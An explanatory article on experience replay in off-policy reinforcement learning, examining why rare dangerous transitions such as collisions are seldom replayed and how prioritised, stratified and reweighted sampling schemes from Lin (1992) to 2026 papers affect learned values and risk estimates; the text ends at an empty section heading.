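# Replaying Rare Dangerous Experience in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning

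## How replay buffers work and why dangerous moments are rarely replayed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Many agents keep a record of their past steps and train on random draws from it, a technique called experience replay. For a robot or a simulated car, most of the recorded steps are uneventful. Collisions, falls and near misses make up a tiny part of the record, so the agent rarely trains on them, although they matter more for safety than almost anything else in it. Researchers have tried drawing the dangerous steps more often, keeping them longer, or producing more of them on purpose.

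### States, actions and the Q-function

At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r, a number measuring how well the step went, and the environment moves to a next state s′. Work on safety often adds another number, the cost c, which might be 1 for a violation (a step that breaks a safety constraint, such as a collision) and 0 for any other step. A transition is one stored step, with its state, action, reward, next state and any cost.

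A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (slightly below 1) once for every step of delay. To compare actions it learns a Q-function: Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. If the agent already knew the best value available at s′, the value of the present action would be r plus γ times that value. The Bellman equation expresses this relation, and Q-learning turns it into an update rule. The gap between that target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

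δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The update moves the estimate part of the way towards the target, by a step size α:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

When s′ ends the episode there is no future to add, and the target is r alone.

In a small problem, Q can be a table with one entry per state-action pair. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network or DQN, that computes Q from a video game's screen images. Each update changes the network's parameters by an amount proportional to δ, which also shifts the estimates for many other states. To keep the targets steadier, later versions usually compute them with a slower-changing copy of the network, called the target network.

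A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance or the discounted amount of future violations. Its update is much the same, but it uses the cost instead of the reward and usually replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent's own policy would choose next.

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from steps that another policy produced. Its target uses the value of the next action that current estimates rate highest, regardless of what the agent did next, so a transition stays usable long after the agent's behaviour has changed. Replay depends on this property, and Mnih and colleagues gave it as their reason for choosing Q-learning.

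### From Lin's replay to the million-step buffer

Experience replay goes back to Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. His simulated agent had to survive among food, obstacles and moving enemies. The learning algorithms of the time used each experience once and threw it away. Lin thought this wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others involve damage. Dangerous experience was therefore part of his original motivation for storing experiences and presenting them to the algorithm again. He cautioned that the laws governing the environment should not change, or should change only slowly, because otherwise old experience may become irrelevant or harmful. This requirement matters for robustness, meaning safe performance under conditions that differ from those of training, such as new starting states or disturbances.

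DQN made replay standard. It kept the last million frames of play in a replay buffer and trained on batches of 32 transitions sampled uniformly, so every stored transition had the same chance of entering a batch. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for replay. First, the agent can use each step of experience in many updates. Second, random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive steps. Third, mixing data from many past policies damps the feedback that occurs when the agent's current policy determines what it trains on next.

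The buffer is first in, first out, so once it is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest one. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines the replay ratio as the number of updates per environment step. The best-known version of DQN, from 2015, has a ratio of 0.25, or one update every four steps. With batches of 32, each transition is drawn eight times on average, as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) reports.

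Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the buffer does not distinguish important transitions and always overwrites old ones with recent ones, and that uniform sampling treats all stored transitions as equally important. According to *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi, Du and colleagues, 2026), nearly every off-policy deep learning agent still uses a first-in-first-out buffer of one million transitions and samples from it uniformly. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) also describes uniform replay as a common default in recent algorithms for continuous control tasks, such as robot locomotion.

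### What uniform sampling does to 200 violations

If a full buffer holds 1,000,000 transitions and 200 of them are violations, a batch of 256 draws contains on average 256 × 200 / 1,000,000, or about 0.051, violations. The chance that a batch contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^256, or just under 5%.

The agent does train on dangerous transitions. Suppose it makes one update per environment step. A transition stays in the buffer for 1,000,000 steps, and each of the 256 draws per step picks it with probability one in a million, so the sampler draws it about 256 times before eviction, whether it records a violation or an empty road. This count depends on the number of draws per environment step, which Korniak and colleagues call the replay volume, and not on the size of the buffer.

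Transitions go undrawn only when the replay volume is very low. Schaul and colleagues noticed that some of DQN's transitions left the buffer without being replayed; with an average of eight draws per transition, this would happen to about one in 3,000 by chance alone. Korniak and colleagues mention an algorithm for large parallel simulations that makes one update for every 64 steps. With batches of 256, each transition would be drawn four times on average, and about one in 55 would never be replayed, which amounts to three or four of the 200 violations.

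The main problem is that violations make up only 0.02% of the draws, and replaying more doesn't change this share because it raises every transition's count in the same proportion. The network minimises the average squared error over the buffer. If its estimates are wrong by 10 units on all 200 violations, this adds 0.02 to that average, about as much as an error of 0.14 units on everything else. If the network cannot fit everything, correcting its estimates for the violations therefore does little to reduce the error it minimises.

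A large penalty partly compensates for how rarely violations are replayed, because the gradient (the direction and size of the parameter change) grows with the TD error. If a typical violation has a TD error 100 times that of a routine step, violations' share of the total gradient rises to about 2%. But DQN removes most of this benefit because it sets all negative rewards to −1 during training, so a catastrophe receives the same penalty as any other negative event.

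In *Prioritizing States with Action Sensitive Return in Experience Replay*, Keijzer (2023) points out that irrelevant samples waste a table-based learner's computing time but don't change its other entries, whereas in a network they change parameters that other states share. The effect is worst in small networks, which have little spare capacity. He concludes that a lower value error on a uniformly sampled buffer need not produce a better policy.

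*Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) measured the effect in a small gridworld, where a narrow corridor connected the main room, which contained the goal, to an annex. Of 40,000 stored transitions, 5% came from the corridor and annex. The network had two hidden layers of 24 units, each batch held 256 draws, and the results were averaged over 20 random seeds. Under uniform sampling, the trained agent reached the goal from 88.2% of the starting cells in the rare region. Using the region labels to take half the draws from each region raised this to 98.7% and reduced the error of Q there from 3.33 to 1.06, but increased the error in the main room from 0.31 to 0.72. Nothing in the annex was dangerous, so the experiment tested only the effect of rarity. Still, uniform sampling already performed badly in the rare region, even though that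 region's share of the data was 250 times the share of violations in the example above.

Korniak and colleagues compared uniform sampling with a rule that favours recent transitions on 13 simulated humanoid tasks, and found that the rule's advantage faded as the replay volume grew. Their explanation is that with enough draws, even uniform sampling covers many recent transitions. Violations are rarer than recent transitions, and whether repetition can make up for their small share of the gradient depends on the network's capacity. The experiments do not settle this question for safety because they measured task performance.

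### Four problems that look like one

A sampling rule can directly correct for the small share of violations in the buffer by drawing them more often. Three other problems tend to accompany this small share, and more frequent sampling helps less with those.

Rare replay slows the spread of value backwards in time. A collision usually ends the episode in the stored data, so its target is the immediate reward. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, marks every collision as terminal even where the robot carries on after the crash, and the penalty lands on the step where the failure happens. The penalty reaches the previous step only through that step's own target, after the collision's estimate has changed. In the example, the sampler draws any given transition about once in 3,900 updates. Even with a table whose entries jump straight to their targets, carrying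 a penalty through the last ten transitions of a crash takes ten draws in the right order, or about 39,000 updates on average. A network can shorten the wait by generalising from similar crashes, while a slow target network lengthens it.

The Q-learning target uses the value of the best action at s′, so if braking there would still avoid the barrier, that value stays high and the penalty rightly goes no further back. A transition is failure-adjacent if another action might still have avoided the violation. The agent can learn more from such transitions than from the crash itself, because its choice of action can still change the outcome. A sampling rule can help by favouring failure-adjacent transitions along with the violations, or by drawing them in a useful order. Lin replayed sequences backwards so that one pass would propagate the penalty from the end of an episode to its beginning.

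Using an n-step return as the target also speeds up the spread. The return sums the rewards of n consecutive stored steps before adding an estimate of later rewards, so with n = 3 a crash enters the targets of the two preceding steps at once. This introduces a bias because the intermediate actions came from an older policy. As Panahi and colleagues note, older policies were probably worse, which makes the targets too pessimistic. An early state may then get a low value because of a crash that the current policy would avoid.

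Schaul and colleagues separate the choice of which experiences to store from the choice of which to replay. A sampling rule makes only the second choice, so it does not decide which experiences are evicted. In *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025), a study of driving at intersections without traffic lights, collisions were frequent early in training, when actions were largely random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) observes that unsafe events in general become scarce later in training. The oldest part of the buffer is therefore likely to have the highest share of violations, and a first-in-first-out rule deletes that part first. If the agent in the example stopped crashing, its buffer would contain no crashes a million steps later.

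A larger buffer keeps old transitions for longer. Fedus and colleagues enlarged the buffer tenfold, to ten million transitions, on 14 Atari games. DQN's score rose by only 0.1%, while that of Rainbow, an agent that adds several components to DQN, rose by 28.7%. With the large buffer, agents generally did better when it held only data from recent policies. They did worse in two games with very sparse rewards, apparently because recent data alone seldom led them to the reward. This suggests that old data can be worth keeping when the informative event is scarce, although these games involved rare rewards rather than rare harms.

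Which transitions a buffer keeps also matters. Panahi and colleagues compressed 1,000 transitions from Pinball, a simulated ball-control task, into about 100. When they kept isolated single steps, the value estimates diverged because each target relied on the value of a next state that no stored transition updated. When they kept ten-step transitions, each beginning where the last one ended, the values were correct. A terminal collision can safely be stored alone because it has no next state, but the steps leading up to it can't be. An archive of near misses would also need to include the steps that followed them.

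Last, there may be too few distinct failures. Of the 200 violations, 150 might be the same car clipping the same corner. No sampling rule can add a failure that the agent never had, and replaying a small set heavily can also harm learning.

### Drawing unevenly, with or without a correction

A sampling rule gives each transition i a probability q(i) of being drawn, and these probabilities add up to 1. Uniform sampling sets q(i) = 1/N for a buffer of N transitions. Safety-weighted sampling means choosing q so that danger-related transitions are drawn more often than they would be under uniform sampling. Some methods give each transition a numerical priority that determines q(i); Schaul and colleagues base theirs on the TD error. Others use stratified sampling, which fills fixed shares of each batch from separate groups of transitions.

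Drawing unevenly changes what the network learns to fit. One can undo the change with an importance weight, a factor on each transition's loss that offsets its being drawn more or less often than under a reference distribution. With uniform sampling as the reference, the weight is w(i) = 1/(N q(i)). Write g(i) for the gradient from transition i. The expected weighted gradient of one draw is

Σ q(i) · w(i) · g(i) = Σ q(i) · g(i) / (N q(i)) = (1/N) Σ g(i)

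The q(i) terms cancel, leaving the expected gradient of uniform sampling. This requires only that q(i) be above zero for every transition.

Reserving 10% of each batch for the 200 violations gives each violation q(i) = 0.1/200 = 0.0005. This is 500 times the uniform probability, so its full weight is 1/500. Each routine transition has 0.9 times the uniform probability and a weight of about 1.11.

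| | Uniform sampling | 10% reserved for violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per batch of 256 | 0.051 | 25.6 |
| Draws of each violation over a million updates | 256 | 128,000 |
| Draws of each routine transition over a million updates | 256 | 230 |
| Full importance weight of a violation | 1 | 0.002 |
| Violations' share of the total weight after full correction | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Full weighting brings the violations back to 0.02%. Only the variance has changed. About 26 violations now make a small contribution to the update in every batch, whereas under uniform sampling a violation makes a large contribution in one batch out of twenty. Steadier updates can help a network learn, but they do not give violations more weight in the objective. When Saxena and Scheinker applied the full correction, their training matched uniform sampling, so they dropped the correction and accepted the altered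 objective.

Conversely, drawing uniformly and multiplying the loss by 500 for each violation and by 0.9 for everything else gives the same expected gradient as the reserved 10% without weights. Keijzer notes that reweighting and resampling converge to effectively the same thing with very large batches and many updates per new sample. At ordinary batch sizes they differ, because with reweighting, violations still appear in only one batch out of twenty, where their loss is multiplied by 500.

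Leaving out the weights makes the agent misjudge risk when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a manoeuvre on a wet road ends in a collision once in 100 tries. With 10% of the batch reserved and no correction, the sampler draws each stored collision about 555 times as often as each safe outcome. Collisions then make up 85% of the agent's training data for that manoeuvre, so it would learn that the risk is 85% instead of 1%. Keijzer avoids this by making the sampling probability depend only on the state, before the outcome is known. The agent then visits dangerous states more often in training but still sees their good and bad outcomes in the true proportion.

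At 128,000 draws per violation, the other danger is overfitting. Lin warned in 1992 that replaying an experience as often as possible is harmful because the network becomes too specific to it. In his example, an action brings a great penalty 80% of the time and none the other 20%. An agent that trains repeatedly on one lucky escape learns to treat the action as harmless. Overtraining can also make an agent avoid a harmless action after one unlucky crash, or learn the 200 situations in which it has crashed but little about the next one. More generally, Schaul and colleagues found that when they always replayed the transitions with the largest errors, the draws lacked diversity, which made the system prone to overfitting.

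Korniak and colleagues also provide some support for this. They compared three samplers that favoured recent data to the same average degree but differed in entropy, a measure of how evenly the draws spread over the buffer. The most concentrated sampler did worse than uniform sampling, and the most even one did best. However, entropy over the whole buffer is a poor measure of excessive repetition in safety-weighted replay. Reserving a tenth of each batch for 200 transitions lowers it only from 13.8 to 13.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), because the other nine tenths are still drawn from the whole buffer. The number of draws per distinct violation shows the repetition more clearly. It would fall from 128,000 to 12,800 if the buffer held ten times as many violations, or if the reserved share were cut to 1%. A 1% share would still put between two and three violations in each batch,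 50 times what uniform sampling provides.

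## Prioritised experience replay: drawing transitions by prediction error

Prioritised experience replay, which Schaul and colleagues published in 2015, draws a transition more often the larger its TD error was when the agent last trained on it. Unlike reserving a share of each batch for violations, it doesn't require someone to decide beforehand which transitions count as violations. A crash that the agent did not predict has a large TD error, so the method should draw it often. Some later sampling rules change only the priority, for instance by using the error of a safety critic.

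Ideally, a transition's priority would be how much the agent can currently learn from it. Nobody can measure that directly, so Schaul and colleagues used the size of the TD error, which Q-learning already computes, as a proxy. The idea goes back to prioritised sweeping, a planning method that starts by updating the states whose values would change most.

### The algorithm step by step

The simplest rule would always replay the transition with the largest error. Besides its lack of diversity, this has two faults. The agent recomputes a TD error only when it replays the transition, so one with a small error at first may leave the buffer before its turn comes again. A random spike in the reward can also push a transition to the front for no good reason. Schaul and colleagues therefore made the choice random, with the probability

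P(i) = p(i)^α / Σ p(k)^α

where p(i) is the priority of transition i and the sum runs over the whole buffer. The exponent α sets how strongly the priorities count. At α = 0 sampling is uniform, and at α = 1 a transition with twice the priority comes up twice as often.

The priority has two variants. The proportional variant uses p(i) = |δ(i)| + ε, where the small constant ε ensures that transitions with zero error can still be sampled. The rank-based variant uses p(i) = 1/rank(i), where the transition with the largest error has rank 1. Ranks depend only on the order of the errors, so a single very large error cannot dominate the sampling.

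Training then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and stores the new transition with the highest priority so far (1 for the very first). It has no TD error for this transition yet, and the high priority makes an early first replay likely.
2. Every few steps it draws a batch according to P(i).
3. It gives each drawn transition the importance weight w(i) = (1/(N P(i)))^β and divides by the largest weight, so that weights only ever shrink an update.
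4. It computes each TD error and writes its size back as the new priority. All other transitions keep their old priorities.
5. It multiplies each gradient by the weight and the TD error, adds up the results and changes the network.

The exponent β sets how much of the uneven sampling the weights undo. Schaul and colleagues raised it linearly from a starting value to 1 at the end of training, reasoning that bias matters most near convergence because the policy and targets keep changing before then anyway. This schedule is awkward for dangerous transitions because any extra weight that crashes had in the objective fades by design as β approaches 1, where the correction is complete.

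The proportional variant stores priorities in a sum tree, because adding up a million priorities for every draw would be slow. A sum tree is a binary tree whose leaves hold the priorities and whose other nodes each hold the sum of their two children. To draw a transition, the sampler picks a random number between zero and the total at the root. At each node, it goes left if the number is smaller than the left child's sum; otherwise it subtracts that sum and goes right. For example, with leaves of 1, 1, 16 and 2 and a random number of 7, it goes right at the root (7 − 2 = 5) and then left (5 is less than 16), which leads to the third leaf. With a million transitions, each draw takes about 20 such steps, and changing a priority means updating only the sums above it. For a batch of 32, the sampler splits the total into 32 equal ranges and picks a random number from each.

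### A buffer of ten transitions with one crash

Suppose a buffer holds nine routine transitions with a TD error of 0.1 each and one crash with an error of 10. Using the exponents that Schaul and colleagues chose for Atari (0.6 for the proportional variant and 0.7 for the rank-based one), and ignoring ε, the probabilities are:

| Sampling rule | Chance that a draw picks the crash |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% |
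| Rank-based, α = 0.7 | 25% |
| Proportional, α = 0.6 | 64% |
| Proportional, α = 1 | 92% |
| Proportional, α = 0.6, after the crash's error has fallen to 0.1 | 10% |
| Proportional, α = 0.6, after the crash's error has fallen to 0.01 | 2.7% |

At the starting value β = 0.4, the crash has a weight of 0.33 and each routine transition a weight of 1. The crash then accounts for 37% of the total weight in an average batch instead of 64%. At β = 1, its weight drops to 0.063 and its share to 10%, the same share as under uniform sampling.

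The effect is weaker in a realistic buffer. The earlier example had 200 violations among a million transitions. If a violation's error is again 100 times a routine one and α = 0.6, each violation is drawn about 16 times as often as a routine transition, so violations make up 0.32% of draws instead of 0.02%. A batch of 256 would contain 0.8 violations on average. The Atari agents also clipped TD errors to the range from −1 to 1. If routine errors are 0.1, clipping reduces the factor of 16 to 4.

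### Blind Cliffwalk and Atari

Schaul and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task called Blind Cliffwalk. It has n states in a row and two actions. The right action moves the agent forward, the wrong one ends the episode, and the only reward, of 1, comes after n right actions in succession. Which action is right varies between states, so the agent cannot generalise. The researchers filled the memory by running every possible sequence of n actions, which produced 2^(n+1) − 2 transitions. At n = 16, the largest size they tried, only one of the 131,070 transitions carried the reward.

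"Prioritized Experience Replay" reports how many updates Q-learning needed to bring its mean squared error below 0.001. An oracle that always picked the transition that would most reduce the overall error needed exponentially fewer updates than uniform sampling. Greedy selection by TD error also greatly reduced the number of updates when the Q-function was a table, and both randomised variants of this selection gave large speed-ups with a linear function.

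The rare event in this task is success, despite the task's name. All other episodes end in a fall, which carries no penalty. A rare crash with a negative reward would pose the same problem, provided that the same action always led to it. The task's outcomes are deterministic, so a large TD error always marks something the agent can still learn.

The Atari experiments covered 49 games with DQN and 57 with Double DQN, which reduces overestimation by choosing the next action with the current network but taking its value from the target network. Scores are normalised so that 0% is random play and 100% is human play. Adding rank-based priorities to DQN raised the median score from 48% to 106% and improved the score in 41 of the 49 games. With Double DQN, the median rose from 111% to 113% for the rank-based variant and to 128% for the proportional one. The proportional variant matched Double DQN's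 final median performance after 38% of the training time. These were the best published Atari results of 2015.

The evaluation tested robustness slightly by starting each test episode from a position taken from a human player's game, so an agent could not succeed by repeating one memorised sequence. However, the normalised scores come from a single training run per game, and they measure points, not avoidable deaths or other violations.

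A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on rare events. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training examples of the digits 0 to 4 from a standard set of handwritten digits and left the test set balanced. Prioritised sampling, with α = 1 and no correction, classified the test digits better than uniform sampling. It performed nearly as well as a method that used the known imbalance to multiply the errors on rare digits by 100. Errors on rare classes shrink more slowly, so those examples keep a high priority without being labelled as rare. Unlike a digit's fixed label, however, a Q-learning target changes with the network, and the same action can end well or badly.

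### Prediction error as a stand-in for danger

A crash loses its priority once the network predicts it well. In the buffer of ten, the sampler eventually picks it less often than uniform sampling would. This does no harm while the prediction stays right, but training on routine driving changes the shared parameters and can make the prediction wrong again. The crash's priority would stay low until its next replay, because the agent recomputes the error only then. With DQN's average of eight draws per transition, a crash sampled at a quarter of the usual rate is replayed about twice before eviction.

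Transitions just before a failure have a related problem. The step before a crash has a small TD error until the estimated value of the crash changes. If the agent replays this step too early, it stores a low priority, which stays low even after the true error has grown. In an appendix, Schaul and colleagues suggest that whenever the agent replays a transition, it should add the size of that transition's TD error to the priority of the step before. They also propose a priority bonus that grows with the time since a transition was last replayed.

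Prioritised replay also ignores the sign of the prediction error, so an unexpected reward and an unexpected collision get the same priority if their errors are equally large. Schaul and colleagues tried favouring transitions that turned out better than expected, arguing that a transition can turn out worse in many ways but better in only one. Their preliminary results were inconclusive. A safety application would need to favour transitions that turned out worse than expected.

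Random outcomes cause the most persistent problem with prioritising by error. Suppose the wet-road manoeuvre from the previous section ends in a collision one time in 100, with a reward of −100, and otherwise gives a reward of 0. Its correct value is −1. Even after the network has learned this value exactly, each stored collision has an error of 99 and each safe pass an error of 1, and further training cannot remove these errors. With α = 0.6, the sampler keeps drawing each collision about 16 times as often as each safe pass, although the network has nothing left to learn from either. Schaul and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and tried prioritising transitions by how much their error had changed since they were last replayed. This did no better than using the error itself, but their test environments had very little randomness.

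### How prioritised sampling changes the loss function

How far does this distort the learned value? Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, supply the tool for working it out. Call the priority of a transition pr(i) and the average priority λ, so that each draw picks transition i with probability pr(i)/(λN). If the agent minimises a loss L, the expected gradient is

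Σ pr(i)/(λN) · ∇L(δ(i)) = (1/N) Σ [pr(i)/λ] · ∇L(δ(i))

The right-hand side is also the expected gradient under uniform sampling for a different loss, whose gradient is pr(i)/λ times that of L. Every sampling rule based on priorities therefore has the same expected gradient as uniform sampling with another loss function. For instance, drawing in proportion to |δ| and minimising the absolute error updates the network in the same average direction as drawing uniformly and minimising the squared error.

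Prioritised replay samples transitions in proportion to |δ|^α, and the importance weights cancel part of this factor, leaving |δ|^(α − αβ). A loss proportional to |δ|^τ has a gradient proportional to |δ|^(τ − 1). Multiplying the two shows that the agent in effect minimises |δ| to the power τ + α − αβ. With the squared error (τ = 2), this power exceeds 2 until β reaches 1. Minimising the squared error gives the mean, and higher powers pull the estimate beyond the mean towards the outliers.

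The table applies this result to the wet road, with α = 0.6. It assumes plenty of data, up-to-date priorities and a separate table entry for the manoeuvre. The Huber loss, which DQN uses, is the squared error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that.

| Loss | Sampling | Learned value (correct: −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Uniform | −1.0 |
| Squared error | Prioritised, β = 0 | −5.4 |
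| Squared error | Prioritised, β = 0.4 | −3.3 |
| Squared error | Prioritised, β = 1 | −1.0 |
| Absolute error | Uniform | 0 |
| Huber | Uniform | −0.01 |
| Huber | Loss-adjusted priorities | −0.16 |

Prioritised replay with the squared error makes the manoeuvre look three to five times as dangerous as it is. Large errors of either sign produce this bias, so although it adds caution here, it makes a gamble with a rare large prize look too attractive in the same proportion.

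The last row shows the fix that Fujimoto and colleagues propose, which combines the Huber loss with the priority max(|δ|^α, 1), so that all transitions with errors below 1 are equally likely to be drawn. This keeps the effective power at 2 or less and removes the bias towards outliers. On the wet road it also makes the agent underestimate the risk by a factor of six, because the rare collision is the outlier. The result depends on the reward scale. If the penalty were small enough to keep every error below 1, the method would reduce to uniform sampling with the squared error and give the correct mean.

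To test how much of the benefit comes from the sampling itself, Fujimoto and colleagues also compared their adjusted priorities with the twin loss under uniform sampling, on five simulated robots with ten runs each. On Humanoid, the hardest robot, the basic agent (TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions) scored 6,438. Ordinary prioritised replay lowered this to 5,629, while the adjusted priorities raised it to 7,856 and the twin loss to 8,266. The scores for the adjusted priorities and the twin loss did not differ meaningfully on any robot. In these tests, the gain came from the new objective, and the choice of which transitions to draw had no visible effect.

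On ten Atari games, the sampling mattered more. The adjusted priorities beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine games, by 53% on average, while the twin loss did worse than ordinary prioritised replay in six. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards and long horizons in some of the games. Rare violations are more like the Atari case than the robot one, because changing the loss can affect what is learned from a violation only when a batch contains it.

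### Stale priorities, thin coverage and neural networks

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) showed a similar equivalence for ordinary regression, where drawing examples in proportion to their error and training on a squared loss amounts to minimising the cubed error. They proved that minimising the cubed error reduces errors faster early on, when they are large, than minimising the squared error does. With 1,000 examples that each start with an error of 2, it reduces the total error from 2,000 to 570 sooner. Once errors drop well below 1, it becomes slower because the gradient of the cubed error is then smaller.

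This speed-up depends on the priorities matching the current network. Pan and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a small network to fit a sine curve that oscillates quickly in one half and slowly in the other. Recomputing every example's priority after each update worked clearly better than recomputing only those in the last batch, which is what prioritised replay does. The same was true for a small DQN on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In practice, recomputing a million priorities at every step takes too much computation.

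Pan and colleagues also found that prioritised sampling lost most of its lead over uniform sampling when they cut the training set for the sine curve to 400 examples. A buffer with a few crashes of one kind likewise covers too few states to show where the network's errors are. To address this, they search for states with a high expected error and use a model of the environment to predict what would happen there. The search follows the gradient of the error upwards, with random noise added. This avoids both stale priorities and gaps in the buffer, but it needs a model that is accurate in those states.

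Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, tested whether prioritised replay still helps when a neural network replaces a table of values. They used a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end, where spreading value backwards should matter most. All three prioritised methods learned faster than uniform sampling when they used a table to predict the returns of a fixed random policy. With a neural network, their advantage was smaller, and a version without importance weights or an exponent even increased its error early in training.

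Panahi and colleagues suggest that the bare version of prioritised replay drew the final, rewarded transition so often that the network also gave nearby states too high a value. This created new errors there, which attracted more draws, and so on along the chain. Updating the target network less often reduced the early rise in error, but it also slowed the spread of value, and prioritised replay then had little advantage over uniform sampling. Replaying a crash heavily could similarly make the network give safe neighbouring states too low a value, although they did not test penalties.

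When the agent had to choose its own actions on the same chain, no prioritised method beat uniform sampling, even with tabular values. With neural networks, 50 runs per method were too few to tell the methods apart. None of the prioritised variants consistently beat uniform sampling across several classic control tasks either.

One of the three methods was designed to deal with noise. It learned the average TD error for each state and action and used that as the priority, so that random fluctuations cancelled out. On the wet road, the average error is zero once the agent knows the risk, so the useless replays would stop. The method helped in a noisy version of the chain, where noise hurt the bare version, but it did not beat uniform sampling when agents had to act. Panahi and colleagues conclude that noise alone does not explain why uniform sampling performs so well.

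### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Work from the past two years addresses the same weaknesses with more elaborate priorities. Five such papers report their main results as scores, returns, success rates or learning speed, and none of those results counts violations.

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, separate uncertainty that learning could still reduce from uncertainty due to chance. They train an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a whole distribution of returns. The spread within the average distribution estimates the chance part, while the networks' disagreement with one another and their distance from the target together estimate the reducible part. The priority grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the reducible part to the chance part. On 57 Atari games this did better than baselines built on ordinary prioritised replay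 and ensembles. Dividing by the chance part stops the agent from endlessly replaying transitions whose outcomes it already knows to be random. However, it also gives lower priority to the less predictable of two equally unfamiliar manoeuvres, which may well be the dangerous one.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) address chance outcomes more directly in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*. They group stored transitions that share a state and action, then split the sampling probability into the chance of picking a group and the chance of picking one outcome within it. Prioritised replay distorts both. Their simplest correction picks the group by priority and then draws uniformly from its members. The agent still replays the wet road often, but it sees collisions there in the proportion in which they occurred.

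One of their tests is almost the wet-road example with the sign reversed. A safe action pays 2, and a risky one pays 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so its true value is 1. Under prioritised replay with β = 0.4, the calculation behind the table above gives the risky action an estimated value of 3.3, so an agent would prefer it. The estimate falls below 2 only when β exceeds about 0.7. In the experiment, prioritised agents did end up choosing the safe action, but their success rate averaged over training was 61%, against 98% for uniform sampling and for the corrected methods.

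Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also used FrozenLake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes and occasionally slips sideways. The goal paid 100, a hole cost 300, each step cost 0.01, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. These are the averages of ten runs near the end of training:

| Method | Return | Reached the goal | Implied share of falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 67.7 | 86% | about 6% |
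| Prioritised | 55.7 | 62% | 1–2% |
| Prioritised, uniform within groups | 72.1 | 87% | about 5% |

The paper gives the first two figures for each method. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that the return is the plain sum of rewards, so that successes account for the positive part and falls must account for nearly all of the shortfall. On this assumption, the prioritised agents fell least often and failed mostly by running out of time. They may have overestimated the risk of slipping and avoided any route past a hole, though slow learning could also have left them wandering. The returns varied a good deal between runs, so the difference in falls is only suggestive, but it shows why a lower return or success rate cannot replace a count of violations. The corrected method did little better than uniform sampling.

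The researchers also tested the correction on five simplified Atari-like games, occasionally subtracting 30 from a reward during training and raising the other rewards slightly to keep the average the same. Exact matches between states are rare in such games, so the researchers grouped similar images with a separately trained encoder. The correction reduced the damage to prioritised replay in four of the five games. How well it would work on a real road depends on whether the encoder separates wet roads from dry ones.

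Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2025), in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, adjust priorities for the reliability of the target. A large TD error is misleading if the next state's value is wrong, so they lower a transition's priority when later steps of the same episode still have large errors. The last step of an episode has no next state, so its target is fully reliable. If a crash ends the episode, this rule should favour the crash first and then the earlier steps in reverse order, which is how the penalty must propagate. On three simple control tasks, agents reached the maximum score 21% to 29% faster than with ordinary priorities. On five Atari games, their peak scores were 30% higher on average, with a standard deviation almost as large.

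Many agents for continuous control have two networks: a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. According to Lorasdagi, Cicek and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks*, high-error transitions help the critic but can mislead the actor, because the critic's value estimates are least reliable there. They train the critic on batches with large errors, and the actor on batches whose stored actions are similar to those it would choose now. This improved results on several simulated robots. The same concern applies to dangerous transitions collected by an old, less skilled policy. The critic needs them to learn how bad a crash is, but the actor may learn little from them.

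Researchers have also applied prioritised replay to training language models, where each stored item is a whole sequence of steps, such as a web search. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary priorities consistently made results worse, because the model changes so fast that old sequences stop being useful while their priorities remain high. They multiply each priority by exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the number of training steps since the agent collected the sequence and T is a tunable constant. They derive the formula from a bound on how many stored samples remain useful as the policy moves away from the one that produced them. Compared with training only on fresh data, this improved results by 46% on a question-answering task with search and by 367% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

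Freshness weighting conflicts with the aim of preserving rare failures. After 5T steps, a sequence has less than 1% of its original priority, however instructive it was. As with first-in-first-out eviction, the earliest mistakes are the first to be lost from training. This matters if a later model could still make those mistakes, which an age-based weight cannot take into account.

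## Biased replay that makes the learned policy more cautious

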